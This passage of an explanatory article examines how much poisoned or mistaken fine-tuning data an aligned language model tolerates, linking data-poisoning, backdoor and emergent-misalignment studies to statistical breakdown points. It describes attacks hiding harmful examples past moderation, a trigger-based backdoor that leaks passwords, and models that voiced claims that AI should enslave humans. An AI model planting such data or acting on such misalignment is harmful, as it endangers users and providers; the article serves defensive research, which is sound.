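# What fraction of corrupted fine-tuning data an aligned model can tolerate

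## Fine-tuning, corrupted examples and how loss of alignment is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller dataset, usually to adapt it to one organisation's task or style. The model is normally already aligned, meaning that its developer has trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo some of that training, and the risk grows when the new data include harmful, wrong or planted examples that the person training the model would not want. These are corrupted examples. Their number is the corrupted count k, and their fraction of the dataset is the corrupted share ε, which many papers call the poison ratio or the harmful ratio.

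Some statistical estimators, such as the median, give bounded results as long as the corrupted share of the data stays below a fixed limit. Whether an aligned model has a similar limit matters to anyone who fine-tunes on data they have not read in full. Any answer depends on measurements of harm, which are noisier than they appear from a single published figure.

### What training does to the model

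A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Safety training shifts those probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely reply to a harmful request. Developers do this largely with examples. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as pairs of a harmful prompt and a refusal, such as a question about making a bomb followed by an apology and a no. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete open recipe. The researchers took models that had only learned to continue text, trained them on a mixture of instructions that included three public sets of safety examples, and then trained them on preferences. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers) as everything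 else the model has learned, so later training can change it.

A fine-tuning example has the same format as a safety example. Under OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, each line of the training file holds one conversation, with a user's prompt and the reply the model should give. An airline might pair a question about lost luggage with the answer its best agent would write. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. In a file of 50, one bad example makes the corrupted share 2%.

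Training then makes the desired replies more probable. For a prompt x and a reply y of L tokens, the loss is

ℓ(x, y) = − Σ log π(y_l | x, y_1 … y_(l−1)), summed over l = 1 … L,

where π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is near zero when the model already predicts the reply and large when the reply surprises it. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which a small change of the weights θ raises the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. The software processes examples in batches of B at a time. Nguyen and colleagues write one step, for replies of equal length, with the good and the harmful examples apart:

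θ_new = θ − (η / BL) · [ Σ_good ∇ℓ + Σ_harmful ∇ℓ ],

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Ordinary training computes one sum over the batch and has no means of telling the two groups apart.

Training examples with equal weight in the summed loss can still affect the model by different amounts. For each token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 at the token in the training reply. This gradient is close to zero when the model already gave that token a high probability, and large when it gave the token a low one. An aligned model is unlikely to give a helpful answer to a bomb-making question, so early in training, one harmful example in a hundred can contribute well over 1% of the gradient.

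Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most experiments on this subject use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer computes with W + (α/r)·BA. The rank r is small and α is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 32, the adapter has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the original. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained adapters of this rank on 5,400 coding examples in batches of 128, for a total of 43 training steps. That was enough to make some large models produce violent and deceptive text, so keeping the adapter small does not reliably prevent loss of alignment.

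Preference training works from comparisons. In its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and the loss is

− log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the loss holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Developers use DPO in safety training, and customers can use it for fine-tuning. Corrupting such an example takes no new text at all: swapping the two labels suffices.

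### Fine-tuning as a service

Many customers use a fine-tuning service instead of running this training themselves. The provider aligns a model, the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it and hosts the result. OpenAI's customers upload a file, choose a base model, start the job and receive an identifier for querying the custom model. OpenAI is closing this service and stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026. According to its notice to customers, quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, the last day active customers can start a training job is January 6, 2027.

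Other companies are expanding their fine-tuning services, and some divide the work differently. On Tinker, the service described in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the customer keeps the data and writes the training loop, including the loss, while the company runs the processors and stores the saved weights. A provider that runs the whole job can change the update rule above to limit the effect of harmful examples, but on Tinker that choice is largely the customer's.

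### Where corrupted examples come from

A customer may upload fine-tuning data intended to make a model harmful. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) imitated such a customer in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, hiding harmful questions and compliant answers among passages from books to get them past the provider's automatic moderation. At most 2% of their 5,000 examples were harmful. The attacker chooses this share, so if 2% fails, the next upload can contain 20%, or only harmful examples.

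An outside attacker has less power than a dishonest customer. The outsider slips examples into data that an honest customer collects from users, hired annotators or the web. The attacker described in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) can only add data and has no access to the weights, the training algorithm, the order of the examples or the instructions the finished model will run under. Even so, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported attacks that changed how a model treated a chosen phrase across many tasks with as few as 100 planted examples, all correctly labelled.

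Honest mistakes can corrupt fine-tuning data without any attacker. Bowen and colleagues describe a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news and specifies balanced training data, but ends up with articles that lean to one side on some issues. A contractor who misreads the instructions, or an old support log full of bad advice, would also corrupt the data.

Only planted examples and honest errors fit the assumption that the dataset is mostly clean, which the formal contamination model in statistics also makes. A known tolerance would help an honest customer who can keep ε below it. It would not stop a malicious customer, who can choose any ε, so the provider has to rely on checks of the data and the finished model. An attacker also picks the k examples that do the most damage, whereas honest errors are not chosen for their effect, so a model may be unharmed by a given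 share of errors but severely damaged by the same share of planted examples.

### Three kinds of damage

The most obvious damage is a general loss of refusals. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on chat logs in which some employees answered whatever anyone asked. Afterwards the model explains to any user how to forge a cheque, which it used to refuse to do, even if the request has no special wording.

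A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Suppose an outsider plants examples in a software firm's fine-tuning data in which every request that mentions Bluefern, an invented library, receives code that leaks passwords. The fine-tuned model writes sound code for all other requests, so a test that never mentions Bluefern won't reveal the backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists other triggers that researchers have used, including long text templates, themes and switches of language.

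Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on bad examples from one narrow topic behaves harmfully on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

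These conditions can occur separately. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The conditions can also combine, and the same team produced models that were misaligned only when the prompt contained a trigger. A single test therefore cannot establish that fine-tuning left alignment intact.

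### Scoring harm

To measure lost refusals, researchers give the fine-tuned model harmful prompts that were not in its training data. A second model, the judge, labels each reply, and the harm rate is the fraction of prompts that drew a harmful answer. Papers also call this the harmful score or attack success rate. SORRY-Bench, a widely used test, has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults to terrorism. Its judge is a small language model trained on 2,640 human-labelled replies.

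Other tests measure more than whether the model refuses. Bowen and colleagues scored replies to 50 prompts from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, and subtracted the score from before fine-tuning. Testing for emergent misalignment requires innocent prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had a judge grade each completion from 0 to 10. Prompts that test for a backdoor must contain its trigger, which an honest customer does not know.

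The choice of judge alone changes the measured harm rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight common judges to identical replies. On 520 replies from one Llama 3 model, one classifier reported a harm rate of 1.9% and another 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The first classifier missed fake news and fake reviews, and the second flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. With a judge that graded replies from 1 to 5, the harm rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as harmful and 1.3% when only the top grade did. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated classifier caught 97% of the replies that people had called harmful, but three general-purpose models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%.

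If the harm limit τ, the harm rate above which alignment counts as broken, is set at 5%, the same model could thus pass with one judge and fail with another. The judge's error matters less within a study that uses only one judge, since it affects the results at every fraction of corrupted data. It does not cancel entirely, because fine-tuning can change the type of harmful replies as well as their number, and judges miss different types.

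### How far the scores move by chance

Repeating an experiment gives a different result even when the judge stays the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion, on two public instruction datasets of 14,624 examples each, in versions that omit safety-related questions. Each training run made five passes through the data, and they repeated every run with five random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. They scored the results on SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four passes through one dataset, the harm rate was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a gap of nine percentage points. Neither run included any deliberately corrupted examples.

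Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each at a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes replies partly random. Scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, enough that chance could change a researcher's conclusion. When asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another. Both models were small, but scores also varied widely across five runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was safer on average after fine-tuning than before.

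Other studies have measured the variation that comes from sampling. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated its evaluation on 100 adversarial prompts five times and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 percentage points in the safety rate. Some of that variation came from the attack, which includes a random search. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial answer and compliance. Many of these were borderline requests, especially for copyrighted text. Such changes partly cancel out in an average, so the harm rate varies less than the label on any one prompt.

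Training noise is harder to average out, because each new observation requires another training run. This noise can determine whether emergent misalignment appears at all. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models with two seeds each, and two became misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. Running each condition only once is still common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, so its error bars leave out most of the variation between runs. Chance also affects the aligned starting model. Among the 150 small models of Chang and colleagues, the order of the examples in safety training and preference training accounted for 19% of the variance in how often attacks succeeded.

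This noise limits how precisely anyone can locate a threshold in ε. Suppose the average harm rate climbs from 5% to 15% as the corrupted share goes from 1% to 2%, and the harm limit is 10%. The average curve crosses the limit at 1.5%. If the harm rates of single runs spread over nine percentage points, as in the worst case of Fraser and colleagues, a given run can cross it anywhere from about 1.05% to 1.95%. A steeper curve would narrow that range. Averaging five runs would cut the uncertainty about the mean by a little more than half, but a customer usually deploys the model from one run, and that model's harm rate has to stay under the limit.

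## Contamination and the breakdown point in statistics

Statisticians have studied tolerance to corrupted data since the 1960s, mostly for procedures far simpler than training a language model. An estimator is a rule, such as the mean or the median, that turns a dataset into a number. How far bad data can move an estimator depends on the estimator and on what the source of the bad data can do.

### Two models of contaminated data

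Peter Huber's model of 1964 treats the dataset as a blend of two sources. Each point comes independently from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q is any distribution at all. The analyst knows neither Q nor which points came from it. In this model ε fixes the corrupted count only on average, as Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, spell out: the count follows a binomial distribution with mean εn. For 5,000 examples and ε = 2%, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation about 10. The model suits honest errors, such as those of a contractor who misreads the instructions without having seen anyone else's work.

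In the replacement model, n points are drawn from P, then an adversary reads them all and replaces any εn of them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this strong contamination and lists two advantages over Huber's adversary, who commits to Q in advance and can only add points. The stronger adversary sees the sample before choosing the corruptions and can remove good points. For example, someone with write access to a company's fine-tuning file could delete the few examples that show a refusal, while an outsider who can only submit new support tickets could not.

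The replacement model is at least as hard to withstand as Huber's, because a replacement adversary can imitate Huber's. It ignores the sample, picks each point with probability ε, and replaces the picked points with draws from Q. The result has exactly the distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ. The number of picked points may exceed the allowed εn, but *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that it stays close enough to its mean for the conclusion to hold.

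Blanc and Valiant's main theorem shows that if a procedure withstands an adversary who commits in advance, then running it on a random subsample of a much larger dataset withstands an adversary who sees the data and makes the same kind of changes. If the procedure was designed for n examples, the larger dataset needs on the order of n⁴ points, or more. For 5,000 examples, n⁴ is 625 trillion, so the theorem is of no practical help to a fine-tuning customer. Some increase is unavoidable. Their example is estimating how many of m possible items a source draws from, when it draws them equally often. About √m samples suffice if the adversary deletes samples without seeing them, but about m are necessary if the adversary looks first.

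### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 thesis. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, write a definition of this type for an estimator T at a distribution P as

ε*(T, P) = inf { ε > 0 : sup D(T(P), T(Q)) = ∞ }, with the supremum over all Q such that d(P, Q) < ε.

Here Q stands for the whole contaminated distribution, d measures the distance between distributions and D the distance between results. The breakdown point is the smallest amount of contamination that can push the result past any limit. David Donoho and Huber gave a version for an actual dataset x of n points in 1983:

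ε*(T, x) = (1/n) · min { k : sup D(T(x), T(y)) = ∞ }, with the supremum over all datasets y that differ from x in at most k points.

Suppose a laboratory weighs one object ten times and records, in grams, 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The mean and the median are both 10.0. If a clerk types 104 instead of 10.4, the mean rises to 19.4 and the median stays at 10.0. An adversary can raise the mean to 1,000 by replacing the 9.6 with 9,909.6. To raise the median, the adversary can replace the smallest readings with enormous ones, but the median changes little until half the readings are corrupted.

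| Corrupted readings | Highest possible mean (g) | Highest possible median (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | no limit | 10.05 |
| 2 | no limit | 10.15 |
| 3 | no limit | 10.25 |
| 4 | no limit | 10.35 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit |

In a sample of ten readings, one bad reading can move the mean to any value. The median stays between the smallest and largest good readings with up to four bad ones. With five, it can be the average of one good and one bad reading, and so can take any value. The breakdown point is therefore 1/10 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

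An estimator is translation equivariant if adding c to every reading always adds c to the result. No such estimator can have a breakdown point above one half. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Oja, 2005) gives a short argument. Suppose one copy of the ten readings has the first five raised by c, and another has the last five lowered by c. The first copy equals the second with every reading raised by c, so their results differ by exactly c. At least one of those results must then lie c/2 or more from the original result, although each copy changes only five readings. Since c can be arbitrarily large, corrupting five readings is enough to break the estimator.

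The median also fails abruptly. In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather take 20 points from a standard normal distribution and move them one at a time about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still near zero, and after the tenth it is about 100.

### How the error grows before breakdown

A breakdown point gives no information about the damage at smaller shares. The maximum-bias curve does. For each ε it gives the largest shift that any contamination can cause:

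b(ε) = sup over Q of | T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P) |.

For the median of standard normal data, the worst contaminating distribution Q puts all its points far out on one side. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, this moves the median to the value m where (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, and Φ(m) is the share of clean data below m. The shift is 0.14 standard deviations at ε = 10%, 0.32 at 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, and it is unbounded at 50%. Limiting the shift to 0.3 standard deviations therefore requires ε below 20%, even though the median's breakdown point is 50%.

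The influence function describes the start of this curve. It measures the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single point x:

IF(x) = d/dε T((1 − ε)P + εΔ_x) at ε = 0,

where Δ_x is the distribution that always gives x. For the mean, the influence of x is its distance from the mean, which has no limit. For the median of standard normal data it is +1.25 for every x above the median and −1.25 for every x below. A bounded influence function keeps the approximate bias bounded when contamination is slight, as *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains.

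Multiplying the influence by ε gives a straight line that extends the start of the curve. Hampel (2005), in a comment also titled *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls inventing the breakdown point to indicate how far such lines remain useful. Hampel's rule of thumb is that they are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the line predicts a shift of 0.157 at ε = 12.5%, where the true maximum is 0.180, and 0.313 at 25%, where the true maximum is 0.431. Extrapolating from small corrupted shares therefore understates the damage here, and the error grows as the share approaches the breakdown point.

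For many estimators, the analyst can choose the shape of the influence function. These estimators find the value θ that solves Σ ψ(x_i − θ) = 0, and the influence of a point is proportional to ψ. Setting ψ(z) = z gives the mean, and using only the sign of z gives the median. Huber's choice follows z up to a corner value and stays constant beyond it, so a reading of 104 grams has only as much influence as a moderately high one. Other choices let ψ fall back to zero, so that a sufficiently extreme point has no influence at all. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, call these functions redescending and build a fast correlation estimate from one. Some losses for training on preference data also have this redescending property. However, a redescending ψ can give the equation for θ several solutions, for instance when the data form two clusters,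 and an adversary who knows the cutoff can place bad points just inside it.

Error also grows with the number of quantities being estimated. For normal data with known variance, Kamath gives the error of the median as at most a constant times 1/√n + ε. More data shrink the first term but not the second. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate keeps a high breakdown point, but the worst-case error from contamination grows like ε√d. One of the low-rank adapters described earlier has about 262,000 trainable numbers, so √d is about 512. Dimension also matters in training, because each step averages gradients that have one entry per trainable number.

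A different generalisation, John Tukey's median, avoids the factor √d but is intractable to compute even in moderate dimensions. According to Kamath, fast algorithms whose error depends little or not at all on d have existed only since 2016. Chen and colleagues conclude that researchers should study an estimator's accuracy at each ε as well as its breakdown point, because two estimators that both resist large shares of bad data can differ greatly in accuracy.

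### Breakdown at a finite limit

A harm rate lies between 0 and 1, so no amount of corrupted data can send it to infinity, and under the definitions above it never breaks down. Correlation coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1, pose the same problem. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw adopt a definition made for correlations, in which the breakdown value is the smallest ε that can bring the estimated correlation of two identical variables down to zero or below. The breakdown value of a bounded quantity therefore depends on which results one chooses to count as useless.

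Chen and colleagues put a finite limit δ into the definition itself. They split the data into the clean points and the outliers, and compare the estimate from the clean points with the estimate from all of them. The δ-breakdown point is the smallest ε at which, for some true parameter and some Q,

Pr [ L( T(clean points), T(all points) ) > δ ] > c.

L measures the difference between two results and may be bounded. The small constant c excludes failures that occur only in rare samples. The paper also proves that if an estimator's δ-breakdown point is ε, then under mild conditions its error at that ε is at least of order δ, with a probability that does not vanish. A guarantee of accuracy at a given corrupted share therefore implies a δ-breakdown point at least that high. For fine-tuning, L could be the difference between two harm rates and δ the largest acceptable increase.

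Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a finite limit for the dataset at hand:

The breakdown point of a statistic T on a dataset x of n points, for a threshold δ, is the smallest fraction of the points whose replacement can change the value of T by at least δ: BP_δ(T, x) = (1/n) · min { k : some y that differs from x in at most k points has |T(y) − T(x)| ≥ δ }.

In the weighing example, moving the median by 0.1 grams takes two corrupted readings, so the threshold breakdown point is 2/10. Moving it by 0.3 grams takes four, which gives 4/10. For the mean, it is 1/10 at every δ. The inverse quantity, the largest shift that k changes can cause, is the dataset's maximum-bias curve. If at most k points are corrupted, it also limits how far the observed result can be from the result clean data would have given. Both quantities depend on the data, unlike the classical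 breakdown point. In simulations with 1,000 points, Ke and Avella Medina found that samples with more extreme values tended to have lower threshold breakdown points.

Yes-or-no conclusions also have a breakdown point. For a significance test, it is the smallest fraction of observations that someone must change to reverse the result. Ke and Avella Medina computed it for a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, in which 10 men took calcium and 11 took a placebo. The original data showed no significant effect. Changing one man's reading was enough to make the effect significant at the 5% level, even with a robust estimator that breaks down completely only when half of the smaller group is corrupted. No single change could make it significant at the 0.1% level. A conclusion can thus be far more fragile than the estimate behind it, especially near the cutoff. Declaring that a model's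 harm rate exceeds τ is also a yes-or-no conclusion, and a model that starts just below τ needs little corruption to cross it.

### Estimators that ignore the data

An estimator that returns 10 grams whatever the readings has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather give a less obvious example, an ordinary least-squares estimate of a slope, cut off at −n and n, where n is the number of data points. The cutoffs widen as n grows, so the estimate still converges to the true slope. Its magnitude can never exceed n, so by the classical definition it never breaks down, although one bad point among 1,000 can push it to 1,000. Davies and Gather conclude that comparing breakdown points makes sense only among estimators that meet a further requirement, such as translation equivariance, which excludes both of these estimators. Every proof they knew of that limited the breakdown point of reasonable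 estimators to a value below 1 relied on such a requirement.

Hampel replied that equivariance was never part of the original definition, which was meant to cover correlations from the start, and that breakdown should remain a flexible tool. In another *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Xuming He (2005) thought the cut-off estimator met the definition literally but violated its spirit. He suggested that breakdown for a classifier could reasonably mean doing no better than random guessing.

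Genton and Lucas (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, proposed counting an estimator as broken down once its result carries no information about the clean data. Their example is a time series in which each value depends on the one before. A single huge outlier drives the least-squares estimate of that dependence to zero, which is in the middle of the permitted range, and most people would call the estimate useless. Under their definition, the cut-off slope breaks down after one outlier.

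Davies and Gather answered that adding a tiny term that depends on all the data restores its breakdown point to 1. They also objected that breakdown has to mean a large error. For example, German insurers might have to use a fixed life expectancy for men, which carries no information about their customers. A fixed value of 75 years would do little harm, but 65 would be ruinous.

A finite limit δ on how far an estimate may move rules out the cut-off slope, which one bad point moves further than any reasonable δ, but it still allows the constant estimate, which never moves. Similarly, a fine-tuning service could keep every customer's harm rate at its original level by returning the original model unchanged. A tolerated share of corrupted data is therefore meaningful only if the procedure must also learn from the good data, for example by reaching a stated accuracy on the customer's task.

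The two sides also disagreed about whether a bounded quantity breaks down at all. Davies and Gather took 20 points with a rank correlation of −0.33 and moved them one by one until, after 14 moves, the correlation was 1. Some earlier definitions count that as breakdown. Davies and Gather did not, because each move changed the correlation only a little and every value fairly described the points at that stage, whereas the median had jumped at the tenth move. The same distinction applies to a harm rate. If the rate jumps at some share of corrupted data, almost any harm limit τ gives the same tolerance, but if it rises steadily, the tolerance depends on the choice of τ.

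## What a breakdown point would mean for an aligned model

Applying the breakdown point to fine-tuning requires a counterpart for each part of the statistical definition. The estimator becomes the training recipe, which consists of the loss, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and any safeguards. The estimate becomes the fine-tuned model, and an arbitrarily bad estimate becomes a model whose harm rate is above the limit τ.

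### The definition

Let A be the recipe, θ₀ the aligned starting model and D a clean dataset of n examples. H is the fine-tuned model's harm rate on a chosen test, U is its accuracy on the customer's task, and u is the lowest accuracy the customer would accept. C_k(D) is the collection of datasets that the allowed kind of corruption can produce from D by changing at most k examples. The breakdown point is then

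ε*(τ) = (1/n) · min { k : some D′ in C_k(D) has Pr[ H(A(θ₀, D′)) > τ and U(A(θ₀, D′)) ≥ u ] > c }.

The breakdown point is the smallest corrupted share of the fine-tuning data at which some allowed set of corrupted examples pushes the harm rate above τ while the model still learns its task. The probability is taken over the randomness of training, and c is a small chance of failure that the customer accepts, such as 5%. If the condition holds at k = 0, the breakdown point is zero.

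The accuracy condition excludes corruption that ruins the model so visibly that nobody would deploy it. A model that never reaches u never counts as broken, so the definition applies only to recipes that reach u when trained on the clean dataset.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give an example of why accuracy matters. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 46% to 68% and its harm rate from 5.1% to 6.9%. The safest version trained with SafeLoRA, a method that restricts changes to the weights, had a harm rate of 2.5%, but its accuracy was 50%, so it had learned little. Another SafeLoRA version reached 68% accuracy with a harm rate of 3.2%. With u set at 60%, only the second of these SafeLoRA versions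 would qualify.

In statistics, Ke and Avella Medina also define a one-sided threshold breakdown point, which counts only upward shifts and closely resembles a breakdown point for an aligned model. If clean fine-tuning leaves a harm rate of 4% and τ is 10%, the corrupted examples have to add six percentage points. For a large class of estimators, Ke and Avella Medina can calculate the exact breakdown point from the sorted data, because the worst corruption moves points to one extreme. Nobody has such a formula for a language model. The most damaging text is unknown, and testing each candidate dataset takes at least one training run.

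Experiments can therefore establish only an upper limit on ε*(τ). If 100 harmful examples among 5,000 push the harm rate above τ, the breakdown point is at most 2%. If they don't, a different 100 still might, so showing that the breakdown point is at least 2% would take a proof covering every allowed dataset. Published work often omits even the upper limits, and *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) recommends that researchers who test a protection report the dose of harmful data at which it fails, as well as the range where it helps.

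### What the number depends on

The value of ε*(τ) depends on the starting model, the fine-tuning recipe, the clean dataset and its size, the allowed corruption, the test, and the limits τ, u and c.

In *DataRx* (2026), the loss of safety depended on both the starting model and the learning rate. Mistral, which had the weakest initial alignment of the models tested, lost much of its safety even at a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Higher rates generally gave better accuracy on the customer's task, so a provider can't just choose a very low one. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harm rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

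Dataset size determines the smallest share that can be corrupted, which is one example, and a larger dataset means longer training if the number of passes is fixed. The breakdown point also depends on the kind of corruption allowed, because the same share of corrupted data can do different amounts of damage. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), misalignment rose faster with subtle errors than with obvious ones. The breakdown point for attacks can't be higher than the one for honest mistakes, since an attacker could plant those same mistakes.

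Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer can depend on the test. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, it was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious requests. For models that write out their reasoning, the tester must also decide whether to score that reasoning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scores it because a refusal can follow reasoning that already contains the harmful help.

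A limit can also be too strict for the starting model. The four unmodified models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested had harm rates of 5.1%, 6.8%, 9.4% and 27.0% on their combined set of 1,840 prompts. If τ were 5%, all four would count as broken before any fine-tuning.

### Five premises behind a single number

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* nevertheless warns that performance and alignment can deteriorate by an order of magnitude or more once over 10% to 25% of the fine-tuning data is wrong. This general figure can serve as a tolerance for other datasets only if five premises hold.

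**Clean data alone does no harm.** If fine-tuning on clean data already pushes the harm rate above τ, the breakdown point is zero and filtering out bad examples cannot help. The best reason to accept this premise is that clean examples never train the model to give harmful replies. In *Booster* (2024), fine-tuning an aligned Llama 2 model on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, hardly changed the harm rate and did not lower the loss on harmful examples, whereas training on harmful examples lowered that loss sharply. A single clean dataset that pushes the harm rate above τ would refute the premise for that set-up. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the harm rate rose from 0% to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instruction examples.

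A single breakdown point assumes that harm never falls as the share of corrupted data rises. Otherwise, a model could be unsafe at 5% and safe at 10%, and no single threshold would separate safe shares from unsafe ones. This assumption provably holds for the worst case. Chen and colleagues show that under Huber's contamination model, every data distribution possible at a share ε₁ is also possible at any larger share ε₂. An adversary who can corrupt 2% of the data can corrupt only 1% and fill the rest with clean examples, so the worst possible harm at 2% is at least as bad as at 1%.

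The proof works only if the adversary may plant clean examples. Experiments usually add more of one fixed kind of harmful example, and harm could in principle fall as the share of those examples rises. The best evidence that it does not comes from experiments in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), where safety fell further at higher harmful ratios while task accuracy hardly changed. A drop in the harm rate from one share to a higher one would refute this if it were larger than the variation between random seeds.

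**A breakdown point assumes that the harm rate depends on the share of harmful examples, not on their count or the length of training.** Training minimises an average loss, and copying every example ten times leaves that average unchanged, so the model that minimises it depends only on proportions. One can test the assumption by keeping the harmful examples fixed and adding clean ones. If the harm rate stays the same while the share falls, it depends on the count instead, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found for backdoors planted in fine-tuning data. This matters for any promise expressed as a percentage, because if 100 bad examples break a model whatever the size of the dataset, the breakdown point is 2% for a customer with 5,000 examples and 0.1% for one with 100,000.

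Applying a breakdown point to a real dataset assumes that corrupted examples can be told from clean ones, because otherwise nobody can measure the corrupted share and compare it with the tolerance. A reader or a classifier can recognise openly harmful examples, such as a request for a bomb recipe followed by the recipe. But contamination also limits what anyone can tell from the data. Chen and colleagues prove that if an adversary controls a share ε of the data, no procedure can reliably distinguish two clean distributions whose total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most ε/(1 − ε).

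Suppose 2% of the examples in a locksmiths' college's dataset explain how to open a lock without its key, and the college intended to include them all. A furniture shop's dataset has no such examples until an attacker plants the same ones among its support tickets, also at 2%. If the rest of the data is alike, the two datasets have the same distribution, and a provider who sees only the data cannot treat both customers correctly. The premise would fail for any corruption that raises harm above τ but whose bad examples informed reviewers can identify no better than by guessing, even when they see every example. The 100 correctly labelled examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* suggest that attackers can come close to such a corruption.

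**The test detects the damage.** This premise is most plausible for openly harmful training examples, because the test prompts ask for the same kind of help. Even then, a small test can miss a moderate rise in harmful answers. A model that answers 5% of harmful prompts has a 21% chance of giving no harmful answers on a 30-prompt test. In *CANARY* (2026), an output check on 30 prompts first detected harmful medical advice when it made up 7.5% of the training data. A threshold measured this way may reflect the test's sensitivity rather than the model's tolerance. The premise is false if a model passes the test but behaves harmfully on other prompts, as a model with a backdoor is designed to do.

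Tests can also give false positives. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, its measured harm rate was 49%. The model had learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and the automatic judge classified many of those letters as unsafe.

### A model that fits its data exactly

A simple calculation shows what would happen if training ran until the model reproduced its data perfectly. Suppose a fraction ε of all examples answer dangerous requests harmfully and a fraction a refuse such requests. The remaining examples are about other subjects. The model treats all dangerous requests alike and answers them harmfully with probability q. These examples contribute

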